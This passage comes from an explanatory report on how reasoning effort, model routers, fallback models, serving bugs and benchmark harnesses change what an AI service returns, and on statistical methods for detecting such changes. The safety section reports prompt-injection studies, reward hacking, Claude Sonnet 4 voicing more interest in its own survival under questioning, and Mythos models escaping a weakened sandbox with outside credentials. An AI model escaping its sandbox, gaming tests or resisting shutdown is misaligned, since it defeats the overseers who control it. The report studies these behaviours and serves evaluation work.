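Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort, and max effort was the cheapest setting. Max effort was probably cheapest because every move in a game requires a new request. A model that understands the rules sooner needs fewer moves, which can save more than the extra reasoning costs. ARC Prize gives no explanation for the drop at low effort and no error bars, so the drop could be partly chance. But someone who had tested only "none" and "medium" would have expected a score between 35 and 39 percent at low effort, far above the actual score.

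With a second harness, which preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, all six effort settings scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. How much the effort setting affects scores therefore depends on the rest of the serving stack.

Companies sometimes report reasoning effort when they compare models. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and by 11.4 points at medium effort. Sol thus scored only 1.7 points lower at medium effort. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the drop may be larger on other tests.

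### Does longer thinking make a model safer?

More reasoning effort could make a model safer or less safe. The model may detect that a story about a chemistry teacher is a disguised request for weapon instructions. It may also produce a justification for answering a harmful request, or find a shortcut that passes a test without doing the task.

The best-known evidence that thinking helps models resist attacks comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long they thought. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while text inserted by the attacker pushed them toward a wrong answer. Another test hid instructions in a web page the model read, a form of *prompt injection*. In most tests, the attacks succeeded less often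 as the models thought longer, and the success rate often fell close to zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Extra thinking helped less when the rules for what the model should refuse were ambiguous, because an attacker could look for a wording that the rules seemed to allow. Some attacks also shorten the model's reasoning or trap it in useless reasoning, so a developer who sets effort to high can't be sure that the model will think carefully about a hostile request.

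In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning made models worse. One task described an apple and an orange, added irrelevant information about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but were more likely to mistake a question for a familiar puzzle it resembled. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models relied less on study time, a sensible predictor, and more on facts that had little to do with grades.

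The study also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned longer about being shut down. This is weaker evidence than an observed attempt to avoid shutdown, because the model was answering questions about what it would prefer. But it means that the same questionnaire could produce different pictures of the model at low and high effort.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of tasks. In OpenAI's arithmetic test, the right answer was clear, and more reasoning gave the model more chances to return to it. Gema and colleagues chose tasks in which longer reasoning gave irrelevant details more influence. Real requests can resemble either kind. With more reasoning, an agent that reads a long web page may identify a planted instruction, or it may be more influenced by it.

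Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced. The results for Grok, Claude and Astra show that the effect of effort on ability differs between models and tasks, so safety results from 2025 may not hold for current models. Opus 5's small drop on programming tasks resembles inverse scaling, but it is a drop in ability and provides little evidence about refusals or deception.

A recent Anthropic test measures behavior closer to reward hacking, in which a model reaches its target by breaking the intended rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running an agent. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios,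 Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

The article reports these rates by model but doesn't state the effort level. At high effort, an agent may try more approaches before it gives up, and one of them may be the escape. The agent may also be more likely to recognize the boundary and stop. Running the same scenarios at several effort levels would show which effect is stronger.

A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". "Settings" probably means kinds of situations in general, but the caution applies equally to effort levels.

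### Routers

ChatGPT's GPT-5, launched on August 7, 2025, consisted of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower one, GPT-5 thinking, handled the harder ones. A *router*, which here means a program that chooses between models rather than servers, picked one based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so its choices could change while the weights of both models stayed the same.

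The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the router had been out of service for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose models and to make it clearer which model was answering.

A router failure like this can have a large effect even if both models work normally. Suppose the reasoning model solves 80 percent of hard questions and the fast model solves 50 percent. If the router sends 90 percent of hard questions to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast model, users get correct answers to 77 percent of them. If it sends all of them to the fast model, the share falls to 50 percent. Accuracy on easy questions would barely change, so only users who ask hard questions would notice the drop.

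Developers who used GPT-5 through the API chose a model themselves and did not depend on ChatGPT's router, so a benchmark run through the API could not have detected the failure.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that, as a safety measure, ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month, users noticed the switches and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model separately for each message, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

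OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better. That difference may not come from thinking alone, because the reasoning models were also trained differently. The measure protects only users whose distress the router detects. Testing the reasoning model alone would show how it responds to a person in crisis, but not how often such a person's message reaches it.

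When several models share a name, one can also improve in a new version while another gets worse. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.2 gives separate results for the instant and thinking models on a test of known jailbreaks. The thinking model did better than its GPT-5.1 predecessor, while the instant model did worse than its own. OpenAI attributes some of the instant model's errors to the automated grader. A single score for "GPT-5.2" might not have shown either change.

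Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has given the models in a family their own names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol, Terra and Luna as three models, with safeguards adapted to the abilities of each. But the effort setting may still affect which model a ChatGPT user gets, since the newsletter roo reports that paying users reach Sol through the medium and higher settings. Leaderboards can also group separate models together. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in a single row, with one score per benchmark.

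### Fallback models

A *fallback model* answers when the product blocks the main model from answering. Anthropic chose this method after withdrawing its plan to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic would visibly switch people who asked for help with training frontier models to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

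Fable 5 already used fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology. A *classifier*, a separate program, sorts requests by risk, and Opus 4.8 answers the ones it flags. The first version of the classifier was very sensitive. Understanding AI's reporter triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 by asking "What is protein?", but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic had presumably adjusted the classifier by then, which would have changed which model answered without changing either model's weights.

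How often this happens varies widely between models. In a second post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Thezvi estimated that about 5 percent of an ordinary user's requests triggered Fable 5's safeguards. Opus 5's classifiers are triggered 85 percent less often, which would be about 0.75 percent of requests if his estimate is right. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports one reason, which is that questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences do not cause a fallback in Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those areas.

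Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has two fallback models. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, so a user can receive answers from three sets of weights. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says the new version's safeguards are equally robust. Someone comparing the two versions on biology questions will often be comparing Fable 5.2 with the older model that answered for Fable 5.1.

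Two products with different names can also use the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available mainly to approved organizations. A security researcher who asks both for an exploit could get one from Mythos but get an answer from Opus 4.8 when using Fable.

Benchmark tables mark these mixtures with the words "with fallback". In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" 60 points on its index, and Opus 4.8 by itself 56. The first score describes the product, including any tasks that Opus 4.8 answered. If a share f of the tasks fell back, and those tasks were as hard as the rest, then

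reported score = (1 − f) · main model's score + f · fallback model's score

Fable 5 alone would have scored 60.2 if f were 5 percent and 61 if f were 20 percent. The gap is small here because the two models have similar scores, but on a test of cybersecurity tasks, f could be near 100 percent and the score would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

The reported costs for Fable 5 also include fallback answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of an index task at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $2.03 for Opus 5 at max effort. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that one run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, cost about $2,200, including the fallback answers.

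Artificial Analysis also lists Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback", which means that the main model ran at max effort and another model may have answered some of the tasks.

### When different weights answer

Changing the reasoning effort or the temperature does not change a model's weights. A tester with access to the model at high effort can usually repeat the test at low effort and measure the difference. A router or fallback, however, sends some requests to a different model with different weights. That model may differ in its knowledge, refusals and resistance to manipulation, and no setting of the first model reproduces its behavior.

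Even models in the same product line can behave very differently. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in about thirteen times as many of Anthropic's scenarios as Mythos 5.2. If a product switched from a newer model to an older one partway through a task, the newer model's results would be weak evidence of what the older one might do next.

Testing each model separately would leave out two parts of the product. One is the classifier that chooses between the models. It can miss a dangerous request, which then stays with the most capable model, or flag a harmless one, which only gives the user a weaker answer. The other is the handover, when the second model continues a conversation that the first one wrote. The second model may not receive the first model's reasoning, and it may treat the first model's replies as its own. A test that starts every conversation from the beginning would not cover the handover.

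## How changes in output are detected and why they are missed

Faults, rounding, new settings and switches between models can change a service's replies without producing an error message. Engineers and users then have to infer the change from the replies, which vary even when nothing has changed. The difficulty depends mainly on how many requests the change affects and how much worse it makes the replies.

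### The arithmetic of a rare fault

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of its tasks on a normal server but only 40 percent on a faulty one. These rates are hypothetical, because Anthropic has not published success rates for the requests its router misdirected in August 2025. If a share f of requests reaches the faulty servers, the average success rate is

p₂ = 0.8 − 0.4 · f

An engineer who wants to detect the drop can run n trials before the change and n after it. The required number is about

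n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the original rate of 0.8. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop.

| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Trials needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August) | 79.68% | about 247,000 each |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 73.6% | about 680 each |
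| 100% | 40% | about 20 each |

In the first row, the average falls by only 0.32 points. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, has 500 tasks, so 247,000 trials would mean almost 500 complete runs before the change and as many after it. Using the same problems both times somewhat reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

The last row also applies to an engineer who knows which server handled each request. Comparing requests from faulty servers with requests from healthy ones takes about 20 trials per group, because the faulty group contains no healthy requests to dilute the effect.

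A safety test can need fewer trials to detect the same fault. Suppose the model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests on a normal server and 50 percent on a faulty one. If the fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, the average rises to 1.39 percent, and about 12,000 trials each before and after the change are enough to detect it. Rates near zero vary less from sample to sample, so a small rise is easier to detect.

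### Why Anthropic's checks missed the 2025 bugs

Anthropic normally checks a new version with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try it by hand and release it to a small "canary" group first. These checks did not catch the three bugs, and Anthropic later concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Engineers can't detect a drop of 0.32 points with an evaluation whose score varies by a point between runs.

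Benchmarks can also miss a fault because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a fault affects 16 percent of replies but Claude recovers in three out of four of them, the average score falls by 1.6 points instead of 6.4, and detecting the drop takes about 10,000 trials instead of 680. The smaller drop is partly accurate, since recovery helps users too. But a benchmark usually scores only the final result, while a user also sees the mistake, such as a stray Thai word, and waits for the correction.

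Users reported problems that the evaluations missed, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce. The bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

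### Monitoring inside a company

In a *canary release*, engineers give a new version to a few users and compare their results with everyone else's. This works well when the new version affects most of the canary group's requests, as in the last row of the table, but less well for faults that depend on load. For example, if the canary servers run smaller batches than the rest, a bug like the one in approximate top-k may not appear until the full release.

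After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised continuous evaluation on production servers, which sends test tasks through the same router that users depend on. The tests still have to run often enough. At the worst hour's rate, an engineer would have needed about 680 trials within that hour to detect the example's drop reliably. The test program also needs to open many separate sessions, because sticky routing may keep a single session on a healthy server throughout.

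OpenAI's Codex team ran separate evaluations for each combination of server cluster and hardware, and found slightly worse results on the older machines. Splitting the data makes a local fault much easier to find but also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The team's retention data was therefore a useful second check.

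The team also improved the command that Codex users run to report a problem. Users could now classify and describe the problem, and engineers could trace the conversation to the hardware that had handled it. According to Tibo, the engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Such reports come only from people who chose to complain, so engineers can use them to decide where to look for a fault but not to measure how common it is.

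OpenAI also reduced the number of possible causes. It moved all employees to the setup that customers use and removed more than 60 *feature flags*, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off. It planned to remove 80 more. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, more than companies test in practice.

Tests of narrow behaviors can also reveal faults, because a fault that hardly changes the overall success rate may change one behavior a lot. Anthropic says in its engineering blog that Claude Code's developers at first relied on feedback from employees and users. They later added evaluations of concision and file edits, and then of more complex behaviors such as over-engineering. The company combines these with production monitoring and *A/B tests*, which give different versions to two randomly chosen groups of users.

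### Comparing samples of text

Outsiders can't see which server answered them, but they can compare a service's replies with its earlier replies or with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to both services several times and calculates the similarity of two replies as the share of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic is

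D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

Suppose two reference replies to a prompt match at 40 percent of positions on average, two service replies also match at 40 percent, and a reference reply and a service reply match at 34 percent. Then D is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. To check whether this could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often D is at least 0.12.

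The test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4 percent and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, using 25 prompts and 10 replies to each. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as coming from a particular service. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 *endpoints*, each a particular model sold by a particular company. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The tests of commercial services compared characters instead of tokens, which makes differences harder to detect, so some of the other 20 endpoints may also have differed.

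All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test, and their replies varied less than the reference replies. In one published example, the model had to continue a book citation. All three Perplexity samples named St. Martin's Press and the year 1988, while the three reference samples differed from one another. A lower temperature could cause this, although the testers had requested a temperature of 1.

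Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company learned of the results before publication.

A failed test means that the replies differ, but they may not be worse. On programming tasks, D correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The test is also poorly suited to rare faults. If only a share f of replies comes from a faulty server, D is f² times its value for a fully faulty service, or about 1/15,600 of that value when f is 0.8 percent.

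### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this several times. They then compare each token's average log-probability in two periods:

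S = (1/m) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after, and m is the number of tokens observed. Rounding changes the values between identical requests, so a tracker can't just check whether they are equal. Averaging over repeated requests removes much of this noise.

The researchers compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some versions had extra training, and others had deleted weights or added noise. In the table, *AUC* is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

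| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

The error ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage of using log-probabilities is the lower price. The log-probability method also detected changes as small as one step of additional training.

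The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests with a 5 percent risk of false alarm would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

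No company confirmed any of these changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. An alarm doesn't show what caused a change. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. A test of the first token also misses changes that take effect later in a reply, such as a lower limit on output length. A company could also recognize the unusual one-letter requests and treat them differently. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive, though nothing suggests that this was the purpose.

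### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect small changes from the text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. If d is the difference between the two logits, the probability of the first token is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

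At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with tied logits each have a probability of 0.5. If a small change in the weights raises the logit difference d from 0 to 0.05, the probability p of the favored token rises to 0.993. If d had started at 1, the same change would have had no visible effect, because p would already have been practically 1. At low temperatures, prompts that produce near ties are therefore extremely sensitive to small changes, while the probabilities for other prompts hardly change.

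To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The method depends on the rounding differences that make greedy decoding vary between runs. It would find no such prompts on a fully deterministic server, but a tester could compare single replies there instead.

Later, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each. If two tokens are still equally likely, the model returns the same one all three times in 25 percent of cases, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If all five ties are unchanged, the chance of getting this result on every prompt is about 0.1 percent.

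On a benchmark of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 per year. The best competing method that uses only text, a temperature-zero version of the model equality test, reached 0.88 and cost $67 per year. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, a different model, on January 29, 2026.

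In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 73 to 78 percent, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted costlier reasoning models. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence about the leading closed models. Several of those models reject a temperature setting, which would rule out the most sensitive version of the test. Hidden reasoning also makes testing harder because the tester can't see the first token the model generates.

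### Checking replies against the weights

None of the tracking methods above can show that a service runs the configuration it advertises. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR to check this when the tester has a copy of the weights. The tester runs the service's finished reply through a trusted installation of the model, which takes only one forward pass, and checks whether that installation would have chosen the same token at each position.

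At temperatures above zero, both sides need the same random seed. Many engines sample by adding a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit z_i and picking the token with the highest total. The seed fixes these random numbers, so the tester can calculate

gap = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c)

where v is the tester's token and c is the one in the reply. The gap is zero if they match, as they do for more than 98 percent of tokens when the service is honest. The tester then averages the gaps over many tokens. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model.

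| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache (FP8) | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

These results allow for harmless differences between GPU types, which make small deviations harder to identify. When the tester used the same hardware and software as the service, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

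Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug in which the sampler, for 1 percent of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. With Qwen3-30B on mixed hardware, the average gap did not reveal the bug, because harmless differences elsewhere outweighed it. When the researchers counted only the largest gaps, 10,000 tokens were enough for perfect detection. Anthropic's approximate top-k bug would probably also have caused rare but large gaps, so a company should monitor the largest gaps as well as the average.

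*Cross-entropy* measures how improbable the reply's tokens are under the trusted model. It needs no shared seed, but an operator can manipulate it. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.89, Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights passed this check, but DiFR still detected them.

A tester can also use DiFR without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero. In November 2025, the researchers checked five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest company could pass this kind of check by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

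A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, but the company has to send this extra data. Both versions need the weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run either version. A cryptographic proof could convince outsiders without revealing the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

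### Substituted models and version names

Replacing a model with a different one is usually easier to detect than compressing it. In simulations with 13 models, the test by Gao and colleagues always detected a substitution, except between some closely related Llama models. Between Llama-3.1-8B and its 70-billion-parameter version, it detected the substitution 75 percent of the time. This exception is worrying because a smaller model from the same family is a natural choice for a company trying to save money.

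Karvonen and colleagues describe another audit, the *rank-based uniformity test*. It draws one reply per prompt from the service and about 100 from a local reference model, then checks where the service's tokens rank in the reference model's probabilities. If the service runs the same model as the reference, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test does not reliably distinguish 8-bit from full-precision weights.

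For agents, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model the same situations repeatedly and records how often it picks each option. It then measures the distance between two services by adding up the squared differences between their frequencies. If one service's model looks up an order in 70 percent of cases and issues a refund in 30 percent, while the other's does each half the time, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. With enough samples, this method can detect any difference in how often the models choose the listed options, but it can't detect changes in other details, such as the amount of the refund, if the choice of tool stays the same.

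Users would not need such tests if version names fully identified the model and how it is served. Many companies offer names with a fixed version, but such a name may still lead to a different model, as with Together AI's redirect, and it usually doesn't specify number formats, kernels or routing. A separate code for the backend, such as the *system fingerprint* that OpenAI has attached to API replies, can help only if it covers the component that changed. In the Claude misrouting, a code for the software release might have been the same on both groups of servers, but a code for the server's configuration would have let users sort good replies from bad ones.

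### When the test environment moves the score

A score can also fall because the tester's own computers have changed. Coding agents install software, run programs and react to the results. If the test machine runs out of memory, the task may fail even though the model chose the right approach.

Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources (p < 0.01). That difference is about as large as the drop in the worst hour of the hypothetical example above, and larger than many gaps between leading models.

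ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes a study in which Anthropic compared six setups. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model. Beyond that, it also helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. More resources therefore don't always make a test more accurate, because at some point they change what it measures. Testers have to keep the resources constant and report them.

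Technical problems can also change which tasks count toward a benchmark score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If the 23 missing problems were harder than average, leaving them out would raise the score.

Scores can vary a lot between runs even in a stable environment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models, each with two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

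### Public trackers

Public trackers rerun a benchmark regularly and publish the scores so that users can check whether a model has become worse. Suppose a tracker runs SWE-bench Verified once a day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A difference between two days' scores has to be about 4.2 points to be statistically significant. Averaging 30 daily runs before a change and 30 after it lowers the threshold to about 0.8 points, which is still more than the 0.32-point drop from the example. Collecting the runs after the change also takes a month, longer than most of the incidents described above lasted.

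A tracker's daily scores will also sometimes drop by chance. If each daily comparison has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the tracker will show one or two such drops a month on average. If it publishes scores without error bars, users who already suspect a decline can easily take one of these drops as proof.

Frequent testing is also expensive for volunteers. DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a broad language benchmark. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is about 25 cents per model per round, and a tracker that ran long coding tasks would cost far more.

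A tracker can also detect only changes that affect its own requests. One that calls the API would have missed the three Claude Code changes of spring 2026, and one that runs Claude Code only in new sessions would have missed the deleted reasoning. A tracker's requests may also go to a different region, hardware type or server group than those of a user who complains.

Benchmark trackers measure whether the model still does useful work, which tests based on log-probabilities or near ties do not. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test as an alarm that prompts a closer investigation. People running a benchmark tracker could then save their budget for many repeated runs in the days after an alarm, when the runs are most likely to show whether quality has fallen.

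## What evaluators, developers and laws count as the model

A tracker can show that a service has changed, but whether anyone must repeat a safety assessment depends on what the original assessment covered. Evaluators, developers and lawmakers use "model" to mean different things: a set of weights, those weights running in a particular harness, or everything a company has built from one large training run.

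### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two main scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 games. The same model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

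The two scores also come from different effort settings, max for the lower score and high for the higher one. Comparing runs at the same effort separates the effect of effort from that of the other difference.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

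In each row, changing the harness made a larger difference than raising the effort from none to max, which added at most 27.5 points. Preserved reasoning also reduced token use. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored three times as high when the harness retained its reasoning and compacted its context. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, by contrast, deleted reasoning that the model needed.

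The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it gives no model help that the others lack. But its score can greatly underestimate how well a model performs in a product that preserves reasoning. The Provider Adapter is closer to such a product, but its score applies only to developers who use OpenAI's context management. Developers whose harness discards the same model's reasoning may get results closer to the Standard score.

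According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. When both models used the Standard harness, as Sol had for its 7.8 percent, Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's, rather than the 13 times implied by the mixed comparison.

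ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

ARC Prize now reports the Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. Its testing policy also calls for a configuration listing each model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. Another tester can repeat those settings, but the configuration doesn't identify the number format or group of servers used.

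Some outside evaluators get much deeper access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the firms may see model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

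These evaluators can investigate causes that outsiders cannot see, but most of the work ITPro describes concerns training, alignment and monitoring inside OpenAI. None of the four assignments is a regular check of the public service's replies, so the evaluators could still miss a fault on some production servers.

### Tests with the safeguards removed

Developers who test for dangerous capabilities often use a configuration that ordinary users don't get. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the company tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It uses the most capable system settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses. That version may have to be a separate variant, whose weights differ slightly from those users receive.

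This is a sensible way to look for an upper limit. If a model can't help someone build a weapon even when it doesn't refuse, the public version probably can't either. But the test doesn't show how often the public version refuses, or whether the safety classifier checks every request.

Suppose the unrestricted variant gives useful help with 80 percent of dangerous requests, and the product's safeguards block 99 percent of that help. Then 0.8 percent of dangerous requests succeed. If a routing fault sends 5 percent of requests around the safeguards, the share rises to about 4.8 percent (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 0.8). The product is then about six times as likely to give dangerous help, but the variant's score on the capability test is unchanged.

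OpenAI therefore evaluates safeguards separately from capabilities. Its *Capabilities Report* covers what the model can do. Its *Safeguards Report* covers the ways severe harm could occur in a particular deployment, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The safeguards can include the model's own refusals, monitoring of users, and limits on who gets access. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

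OpenAI regards any single capability test as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better harness. In Astra's results, for example, a tester who used only the Standard harness would have missed more than a third of the score the same model could reach.

In a 2024 review of its own compliance (reproduced in Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic also reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering, or generating several answers and keeping the best. It thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much of the models' ability. Modern reasoning models reason before answering by default.

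Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic publishes *Risk Reports* that present evidence about each model's capabilities and behavior and describe the safeguards in place on a stated date. The policy does not specify which evaluations to run, or what temperature, effort level or number format to use. Readers therefore have to look for the tested configuration in each report, and Anthropic may not have published it there.

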